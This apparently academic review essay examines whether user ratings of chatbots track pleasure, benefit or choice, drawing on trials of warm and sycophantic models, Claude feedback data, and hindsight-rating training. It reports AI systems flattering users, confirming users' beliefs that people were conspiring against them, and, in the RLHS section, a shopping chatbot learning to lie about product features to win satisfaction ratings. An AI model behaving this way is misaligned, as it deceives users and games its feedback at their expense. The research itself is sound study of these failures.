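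The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of warmth on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a month of warmth probably made very little difference either way. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group was better off and the emotional group was about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit rather than harmed them, but people were not randomly assigned to the one-session trial, so this comparison is weaker.

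These questionnaires cover much of what a hedonist counts as welfare, and social ties are on most objective lists. But the questionnaires are broad. If a chatbot had kept one participant from sending a message like Ruth's, her answers about how anxious or lonely she had been might not have reflected the benefit.

### Whether liking and wanting separated

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results with Berridge's distinction between liking and wanting. They use engagingness and likeability to measure liking, and mainly separation distress to measure attachment and wanting. Over the month, liking for the relationship-seeking versions fell while separation distress rose. They argue that liking and wanting therefore diverged, as they do in addiction, but describe the pattern as mild and without the harm that severe addiction causes.

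"Engaging" is a judgement of the model and need not describe a pleasant feeling. A documentary about a famine can be engaging but miserable to watch. "Like" is closer to pleasure, but a person can like a chatbot for its good manners. The mood reports are better evidence of pleasure, although Kirk and colleagues' description of their methods indicates that only participants with emotional topics gave them. Mood changed in a similar way to the ratings. It was 2.5 points more pleasant after conversations with the warmer versions, but the benefit declined by 0.12 points per session with those versions and 0.04 with the colder ones, a difference of only about 1.5 points over the month.

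The measure of wanting has a more serious problem. Each week, participants said how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In Feldman's terms, someone who agrees is reporting attitudinal displeasure, not the pull that Berridge calls wanting. People can have either without the other. For example, a host may be sad that a friend's visit is over without wanting it to last another day.

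Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the final week. By then the conversations had ended for good, so participants were answering the same question about a larger loss. The paid study was also ending, and 93 per cent of participants said they had enjoyed it.

To avoid relying only on what people said, Kirk and colleagues also gave participants a choice. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so staying took extra time for no extra money. 44 per cent stayed, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which suggests that people were not staying only out of politeness, although participants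 were again not randomly assigned to the two groups being compared. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the average effect of warmth was not significant.

The claim that liking and wanting separate also depends on how individual participants changed. Kirk and colleagues fitted one trend to each participant's liking and another to their separation distress, then grouped participants by whether each trend rose or fell. The figures are percentages of participants.

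| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2 | 13.8 |
| Liking fell | 23.0 | 18.1 |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23.0 per cent of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less. But liking fell in about 41 per cent of participants and wanting rose in about 68 per cent, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28 per cent (0.41 × 0.68) would be in that group. The actual share is smaller, so liking and wanting tended to move together. The grouping also uses only the direction of each trend, so it treats someone whose liking barely changed the same as someone whose liking fell sharply.

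Warmth made this group somewhat larger. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also had emotional conversations, there was one more for every 11, compared with people who discussed policy with a colder version. People were assigned at random, so warmth probably caused these differences, whatever the pattern should be called.

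The result on future companionship is easier to interpret. After a month with a warmer version, participants rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future, after adjusting for their initial ratings. A single session had no significant effect a month later. These ratings are people's predictions of their own choices, and nobody checked whether they acted on them. But the result is experimental evidence for the worry that AI systems change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. If developers later asked these people what they wanted from a chatbot, their answers would partly reflect the version they had been randomly assigned.

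### Ratings of a chatbot that takes the user's side

Kirk and colleagues' steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. On standard tests, the average sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to a model that agreed with them more.

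Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, deliberately varied whether an AI took people's side in a conflict. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment had blamed the writer, while GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined that they were the writer and read an AI reply that took either view. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat their actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

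In both experiments, participants rated the agreeing AI's responses 9 per cent higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. They also trusted it more. After talking to it about their own conflicts, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

Participants in the first experiment rated a reply to a stranger's problem, as an annotator does, but were asked to imagine that the problem was theirs. They still favoured the agreeing reply. An annotator's distance from the user may therefore protect her less against flattery if her instructions ask her to put herself in the user's place, as OpenAI's instructions for borderline cases did.

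Participants described the agreeing AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one, so they were not knowingly choosing comfort over an honest opinion either. If a user rates flattery highly because she takes it for an impartial verdict, her rating is a mistaken evaluative judgement, not a report of how pleasant the reply was, even if the pleasure helped cause the error.

The main weakness is that the study compared a model that took the person's side with one told to find fault, so people may have rated the critical model lower rather than rating the agreeing one higher. It is also unclear whether the agreeing AI left people worse off. Outsiders had judged the writer to be in the wrong in the first experiment, but nobody had heard the other side in the second, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Where an apology was due, it may have mattered mostly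 to the other person, so a reply that discouraged it could be bad without leaving the user worse off.

In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants, and again find that people became less willing to repair the conflict. They also find that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did.

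### Choosing a chatbot to continue with

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral model, which is a better comparison. They ran five studies, all with versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a second step removed any flattering or affirming language left in its replies. Two of the studies also included a third version, which challenged the user.

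In the last of the five studies, 500 American adults described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with all three versions, without knowing which was which. They then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. A majority, 54.6 per cent, picked the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Neither the order of the versions nor the topic made a significant difference.

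People who picked the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging version to say it was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. The share who said their version gave the most useful advice did not differ significantly between the groups.

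This is closer to a choice in the economist's sense than most ratings, because the options were replies to the person's own problem. But each conversation lasted only three turns, and people said which one they would like to continue, without committing to it. Their reasons also show that, like Helen and Tom, they applied different standards to the same question. Some chose by how understood they felt and others by how objective the advice seemed.

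Participants gave their explanations after choosing, so these may not be the real causes. Two of the other studies make feeling understood a more plausible cause. In one, 228 people said what support they would want when discussing a personal problem. They valued emotional support and reassurance about their own worth much more from people close to them than from an AI, but valued information about equally from both. In the other, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic version higher on emotional support, reassurance and certainty, but not significantly higher on information. Agreement thus provided the kind of support that people in the first study wanted mainly from those close to them.

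### Satisfaction with human contact

If a chatbot provides this support without effort, people may come to see their friends differently. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by that person, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

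The longest study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. One group had no AI conversations, and the others had 12 with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship and neglecting sleep. After each session, people who used the sycophantic version reported feeling better, more understood and more helped than those who used the other two.

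The same people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others. The statistical analysis suggests that people compared how well the AI and their friends understood them. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues also considered whether the AI had turned participants against the people they discussed. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

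So a style of reply that people rated highly in every session seems to have made another part of their lives slightly less satisfying. The effect is small (about a fifth of a standard deviation). Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this outcome as exploratory, and the comparison is with the neutral AI, not with using no AI. The sycophantic version did no better or worse than the other two on how people felt in general. The result therefore suggests little harm if welfare consists in pleasure, but gives more reason for concern if friendship is good in itself, although satisfaction with a friendship is only a rough guide to how good it is.

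### Thumbs ratings of Claude

The people in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used Claude for their own reasons. It examined their conversations for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the conversation could give the user false beliefs, the user could hand moral judgements over to the AI, or the user could let it make decisions that depend on personal values. In one recurring pattern, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that people were conspiring against them. In another, users asked for the exact wording of a romantic message and apparently sent it.

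To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which a user had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private chats. The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in the flagged conversations with the share in all rated conversations.

For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. The classifier also flagged signs that the potential harm had happened. The share was still above the baseline when a user had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, but well below it when there were signs that a user had acted against his own values. These signs were often expressions of regret. Some users who had sent an AI-written message said that "it wasn't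 me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

The low ratings for regretted actions are unsurprising because the classifier identified these cases partly from users saying they were unhappy. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. A user who believes the AI has uncovered a plot against him has good reason to be grateful, so his thumbs up may be sincere, but it is not evidence that the conversation was good for him.

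Sharma and colleagues list several limits. A rating applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Users choose whether to rate, and problematic conversations may be overrepresented among those they rate. The classifier processed one conversation at a time, with no information about what happened later. Its ratings were within one level of human judgements more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so many mild cases could still have been rated moderate, or the reverse.

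An interaction can also have disempowerment potential without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who could mislead a patient but usually doesn't. A user who asks for a finished message and gets a good one has what he wanted and may be better off. Some of the extra thumbs up may therefore come from people who were glad to hand over a task, and Sharma and colleagues mention that people may want to defer to someone else.

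### From thumbs to a trained preference model

High ratings for these conversations matter more if training passes the preference on to the model. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, for example by asking the chatbot to decide a moral question for the user. They generated 32 replies to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another model marked which replies were disempowering.

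They then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N replies the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over which reply is kept. The share of disempowering replies would therefore rise with N if the model scored them higher than other replies, and fall if it scored them lower. The share changed little as N grew.

The preference model neither reproduced nor corrected for the apparent leaning of the users who pressed the thumbs buttons. The prompts were artificial, and the model that marked the replies sometimes gave different marks to replies with no apparent difference, or changed its mark because a reply ended with a phrase such as "but you know best". Such errors could hide a real tendency in either direction. The average could also be flat because the preference model favoured disempowering replies to some prompts and penalised them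 on others.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial on its own. It considers thumbs ratings often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. That is a reasonable argument for using the ratings to find failures, but a weaker one for training a model to collect as many thumbs up as possible, since a thumbs up is harder to interpret.

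The checks before release had similar gaps. According to a news report, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but none explicitly about sycophancy. The testers who found the update slightly off and the users who liked it may both have been right, if the testers were judging the model's quality and the users were reporting their enjoyment.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would change how it collects and uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The trials suggest that this would help less than it seems. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer versions kept about a third of their early lead in engagingness after twenty sessions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people with the sycophantic version continued to find it more helpful and understanding than people with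 the neutral version found theirs. Collecting ratings later would reduce the reward for warmth, but users who are still satisfied after three weeks of agreement would keep giving high ratings to a model that agrees with them.

### Comparing trials with feedback records

Trials assign chatbots to people at random, so a difference in ratings must come from the chatbot or from chance. Researchers can also ask about mood, loneliness or friendships, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't record. But these trials lasted four weeks at most, and participants talked to altered models, often about topics from a list. Feedback records come from people with real problems, and developers can train models on them directly. However, the records leave out people who didn't press a button, and they don't show whether someone liked a conversation because of the AI's replies or because of what they had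 come for.

The experiments and the usage records complement each other best on the question of AI agreeing with users. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations most often risked distorting users' beliefs through flattering confirmation of what they already believed, but could not tell how the same users would have rated a franker reply. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, people were randomly assigned to get franker replies or not, and they rated the franker ones lower. The experiments can't show how often such conversations happen, but the records give some idea. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076 per cent. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind.

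Warmth did not raise ratings of helpfulness in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but agreement did in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Perhaps people mistake agreement for useful advice more easily than they mistake friendliness for it. Participants' sense of being understood by the AI declined over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial but grew slightly over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. The two used different models, topics and questions, so either result may be specific to its setting, and people may not always tire of a chatbot that pleases them at first.

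These studies show that ratings can rise without any sign of a benefit, but not that people generally give high ratings to what harms them. Warmth had no measurable effect on health, the loss of satisfaction with friends was small, and many of the flagged conversations with Claude may have done no damage. Ratings were lower when users had seen a bad result and recognised it as one, which is the reason for collecting hindsight ratings. But a user who never discovers that the AI misled him will give the same rating a month later.

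## Tests of labelling methods that try to separate the three

Users press a thumbs button without being told exactly what question they are answering. Developers could ask a more specific question, ask it later, or train people to answer it in a particular way. Researchers have tested versions of each approach, mostly on social media feeds, simulated shopping and simple games rather than on general chatbots.

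### Asking what people would ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually want to read with recommendations based on what they would ideally want to read. They first showed 52 social media posts about news articles to 898 people, who rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they ideally would want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's interest in the other 42.

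The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Each rated the 42 articles and was then recommended one of the other ten. Participants were randomly assigned to get a recommendation based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences, or chance. They could accept it or ask for a random article, but everyone then had to read the recommended one, so that the later ratings would not come only from people who had wanted to read it.

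The table covers the 2,504 participants for whom the actual and ideal models would have picked different articles. All rows except the first and seventh show average scores on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
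| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the ideal-preference articles less but felt better off for having read them. If both questions measured only general approval of the article, the answers should have moved in the same direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can report enjoyment and benefit separately.

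The measures of choice gave mixed results. People accepted the actual-preference article more often, but they said they would pay more for the ideal-preference service and were slightly more inclined to use it again. A developer who wants to train on choice has to decide whether that means the next click or the service a person would sign up for.

The benefit question also measures only whether people say they are better off. The ideal model recommended personal finance tips more often, while the actual model more often recommended a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. People who have just read finance tips may believe the tips will help them, but nobody checked whether their finances improved. They may also say they are better off because that seems the respectable answer.

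The comparison may favour ideal preferences for a technical reason. When Khambatta and colleagues simulated the recommendations with their first group, the article recommended by the model of actual preferences scored only 4.4 points higher on actual preference than the one recommended by the model of ideal preferences, which scored 14.8 points higher on ideal preference. Following ideal preferences therefore meant giving up little of what people actually wanted. A better model of actual preferences might have found articles that people enjoyed much more.

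### Ranking posts by what users say they want

Social media companies can easily observe clicks and replies, so they usually rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well such ranking matched what 806 Twitter users said they wanted in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

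Participants read all the tweets in random order. They reported how happy, angry, sad and anxious each one made them, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The tweets that Twitter had ranked highly made people angrier than the most recent ones did (by 0.27 standard deviations), but also slightly happier (0.12), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09). Engagement therefore seems to be associated with stronger feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant.

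People wanted the highly ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted the highly ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so time spent would be a poor substitute for asking people which political posts they want.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the ten highest. The tweets in this feed made people happier and less angry, sad or anxious than those chosen by Twitter's ranking.

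This result is less secure than the others because people reported their feelings and preferences about each tweet in the same survey. Someone who liked a tweet may have answered every question about it more favourably. Also, nobody used the new feed, which could draw on only about twenty tweets per person.

The new feed also contained fewer tweets from people's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about the same amount towards the other side. Stated preference and pleasure agree fairly well here, but neither settles whether the feed is good for the reader. A hedonist might approve of it, while someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself could object that readers learn less about what their opponents believe.

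Even among clicks and replies, some actions match people's considered views better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared each person's ranking of these values with the values expressed in posts. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's ranking promoted.

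Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the person's party. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that the ranking then shows them more of what they argued with. The evidence on people's own actions is limited (961 actions by 149 people), and the study did not test this explanation directly. But chatbot developers face the same ambiguity. A user may write another message because she is absorbed or because the last answer was wrong.

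### Rating a reply after seeing what followed

A more specific question doesn't help if the user lacks the facts to answer it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delay the rating instead. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and its main test was a chatbot that advises customers in an online shop. The training data came from the following steps:

1. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. She asks the chatbot about three products whose features she cannot see.
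2. She buys one of them or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. For example, she finds out that her television does not have 8K resolution.
4. She compares this visit with a visit to another shop's chatbot and says which service satisfied her more.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step, so the customer has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make her prediction more favourable by lying. With the third step, a false claim about the television no longer helps the chatbot once the customer finds out it was false.

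Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by looking only some way ahead. Suppose she adds up what happens over N further steps and compares two replies. Her estimate of the difference between them can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Here r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards possible at one step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the step before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20, and 0.05 when N is 50. The proof assumes that these rewards already measure what is good for her, so waiting reduces errors about the future but not errors about what welfare is.

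### Satisfaction and utility in the shop

To check the chatbots, Liang and colleagues gave each visit a score that they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if she bought a product without the feature she needed
- (lowest price of any suitable product) / (price she paid) if she bought a suitable product

Suppose two televisions have 8K resolution, one priced at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. A customer who needs 8K scores 1 if she buys the cheaper one, 0.77 (1,438 / 1,860) if she buys the more expensive one, and −1 if she buys a television without 8K.

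With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. In one version, the trained chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

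The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and made the comparisons used in this training, so no people rated the replies. The researchers checked the model's judgements against those of people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The model matched the majority every time, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals differed.

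The researchers also ran a study with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone rated the chatbot again.

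| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one misled people much more often. This is strong evidence that, for a purchase with a checkable result, immediate ratings can miss most of the difference in quality.

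However, "true utility" covers only part of welfare. It measures whether a person met an assigned requirement cheaply, and nobody took a television home. A buyer who never enjoyed her television would score 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one. People also give only a single satisfaction rating for the service, before or after the outcome. Hindsight separates ratings based on a prediction from those based on a result, but each rating still mixes pleasure, benefit and choice.

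A customer may also learn too little to judge the result. In one case, a chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher, saying it was the only one with adjustable racks, although another with them cost $770. The simulated customer got what she needed and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the customer learns about every product afterwards, but people rarely find out that much about the options they didn't choose.

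Simulating an outcome for Ruth would be harder still. A model can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would have to predict how her colleague and the rest of the department would react to her message. If the prediction were wrong, her hindsight rating would be about events that would never have happened.

### Teaching people how to rate

A developer can also change how raters reach their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests this with games like Knox and colleagues' delivery game, in which people learn how points are scored and then compare two paths. The researchers tried to get people to judge the paths by either partial return (the points earned along a path) or regret (how far a path fell short of the best play).

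In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed each path's partial return or regret. People's answers moved clearly towards whichever figure they saw, though nobody had told them to use it. This method would not work for chatbot replies, which have no such figure.

Researchers can use training and question wording without that figure. Ten people who learned to calculate partial return gave answers that followed it more closely than untrained people's did, and ten who learned to calculate regret followed regret more closely. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and untrained people's answers were already fairly close to regret, which left less room for training to improve them.

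Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a game with an element of chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards a formula that the researchers had not intended. Developers would therefore have to test their wording before relying on it.

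These experiments separate two ways of looking ahead, but they don't separate pleasure from welfare, because the points in the game could stand for either. They do suggest that annotators could learn to answer a narrow question, such as how pleasant a reply is to read. Training would be less help in judging whether a reply benefits the user when the annotator lacks facts about that user. Annotators can also learn to apply a bad definition of benefit consistently, and a developer, unlike the experimenters, would have no known points to check their answers against.

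An annotator who judges benefit also needs a realistic idea of what will happen after the reply, as in Dandekar and colleagues' cliff road example. For chatbot advice, a developer could tell annotators how users tend to act on such replies, so that the annotators can judge the advice by what Ruth is likely to do with it.

### Asking people for their reasons

Asking raters to explain their judgements, to find out whether they are judging pleasure or benefit, can change those judgements. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students evaluated posters and chose one to take home. Some first had to think about the reasons for their preferences. These students chose a different type of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

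According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two of the five posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the rest were lighter, including a cartoon of animals. The blog Brain Attic (2013) reports that students who gave reasons chose the cartoon posters more often. Wilson and colleagues think that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words. A student who can easily say why a cartoon is funny may struggle to explain why she likes a painting of irises.

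In an earlier study, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams. Those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings. This supports the idea that giving reasons changes people's preferences, but it does not replicate the finding about later satisfaction. Agreement with experts is also a doubtful standard for jam, since a person can enjoy a jam that experts dislike.

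However, participants in *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* were often highly accurate about how they had made a choice, and more accurate than informed observers. The two findings are compatible, since a person may know which features she weighed even if being asked to explain changed which ones she weighed. Giving reasons may also do less harm when the quality being judged is easy to describe, such as whether a tax rate is correct.

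A developer who wants explanations can collect the ratings first and then ask a random subset of raters for their reasons. If those raters later make different choices from the others, or are less satisfied weeks later, the request for reasons has probably changed their preferences. It may be better not to ask for reasons when people are rating a joke or a voice.

### A design with three questions

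None of these studies measures feeling, benefit and choice for the same chatbot replies, both at once and later. The following design would. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for their own problems. After some of its replies, each person answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

- *Feeling:* How pleasant was it to read this reply?
- *Benefit:* How much better off do you expect this reply to make you?
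- *Choice:* How much would you want to keep this reply if you could have only one of several?

The developer also collects evidence that does not depend on these answers. Each person reports her mood just before and just after reading the reply. Sometimes she sees two replies and can keep only one to use, which makes the choice real. Four weeks later, she answers the three questions again in the past tense, and the developer records what happened, for example whether a tenant's landlord returned the deposit or whether Ruth's department gave her credit for her work.

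Tests should randomly assign people to different replies. Some replies could be warmer and others more complete, with the rest of the content as similar as possible. In the four-week trial, warmth raised engagingness but not helpfulness. If it similarly raises people's answers about how they feel but not about whether they benefit, they are probably not answering every question from the same overall impression.

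The developer then calculates how closely each immediate answer correlates with each of the other measures. She should compare each person's answers with that person's own average. Otherwise, cheerful people who rate everything highly could make all the measures seem related. The table shows two possible results with invented correlations.

| Possible result | Immediate question | Change in mood | Recorded outcome | Real choice |
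|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Feeling | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Separation | Benefit | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Separation | Choice | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| General approval | Feeling | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| General approval | Benefit | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| General approval | Choice | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

In the top half, each question is best at predicting the measure that matches it. The answer about benefit predicts the outcome much better (0.42) than the answer about feeling does (0.17). In the bottom half, it hardly matters which question the developer asks. The answers still predict real choices fairly well, but labelling one set "benefit" would add no information.

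The correlations among the three questions are also informative, but only after a correction for careless or unsteady answers. If r is the correlation between two questions, the usual correction is

r / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second),

where reliability is how closely answers to a question correlate with answers to the same question asked again soon afterwards. Suppose each question has a reliability of 0.70. If feeling and benefit have a correlation of 0.28, the corrected figure is 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40, so they overlap but are clearly different. If the correlation is 0.68, the corrected figure is 0.97, and people are almost certainly answering both questions in the same way. Without the correction, 0.68 could look like evidence of a real difference.

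If the answers to every question barely correlated with the recorded outcome, people might be unable to foresee what is good for them, or the developer might have recorded the wrong outcome. Mood and the answer about feeling could agree partly because people report both on a screen within a minute of each other. The real choice and the recorded outcome are more useful checks because neither is an opinion on a scale.

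If people have learned something after four weeks, their later answers about benefit should match recorded outcomes better than their first answers did. A rise in the correlation from 0.42 to 0.60, again with invented numbers, would be a good reason to wait. If the later answers instead match each person's first answers more closely than they match the outcomes, people may be repeating their old verdicts. People also tend to become content with things they can no longer change, so they may be more satisfied after a month even if the reply did them no good.

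### Sensory and attitudinal pleasure

The question about feeling combines sensory pleasure with being pleased about something. For speech, a developer could separate the two by varying the voice and the message independently. Listeners would hear good or bad news in a smooth or harsh voice, then answer separate questions about the sound and the news. These invented averages, out of 100, show a clear separation.

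| Recording | How pleasant is the sound? | How pleased are you by the news? |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth voice, good news | 72 | 80 |
| Smooth voice, bad news | 68 | 22 |
| Harsh voice, good news | 35 | 77 |
| Harsh voice, bad news | 31 | 20 |

The voice changes the answer about the sound by 37 points and the answer about the news by 2 or 3. The news changes the answer about the news by more than 50 points and the answer about the sound by 4. If people were reporting a general reaction to the whole recording, the voice and the news would each affect both answers about equally. As a further check, some listeners could hear the voices in a language they don't understand, and others could read the news without hearing it.

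Music usually contains no news, but listeners can be pleased to hear a piece for reasons other than its sound. The developer could play everyone the same recording and tell a random half, truthfully, that the composer wrote it for a sick child. If the story changed how pleased people were to hear the piece but not how pleasant they found the sound, the questions would have separated sensory pleasure from being pleased about the piece. The story might also change how the music sounds to them, and then the experiment could not distinguish sensory pleasure from the effect of a belief.

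The method would work less well for text. A writer can make a sentence more rhythmical without changing its meaning, but the sensory pleasure is probably small, and readers may also find the more rhythmical version clearer. It would be easier to keep the style fixed and vary whether the reply says something welcome, which mainly tests attitudinal pleasure.

Even the clearest result would not settle the philosophical dispute. Feldman could say that both questions measure attitudinal pleasure, one in a sound and the other in a piece of news. Bramble could say that the good news is pleasant only if it produces the same feeling as the smooth voice. The experiment can show what people take pleasure in, which may be all developers need to know to choose a voice.

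### Cost, privacy and influence on users

The survey need not be expensive. Liang and colleagues paid participants about 13.50 dollars an hour. At that rate, if 1,000 people each spent a minute on each of ten replies, and another minute on each a month later, their 333 or so hours would cost roughly 4,500 dollars, excluding the cost of recruiting people, reminding them and checking outcomes. Many would fail to return after a month, and those who did return might have had better or worse results than the rest.

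A smaller study would save money but could miss the pattern. With one reply from each of 100 people, a measured correlation of 0.20 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.38. With 1,000 people, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.26, which is roughly the precision a developer needs to tell 0.20 from 0.30.

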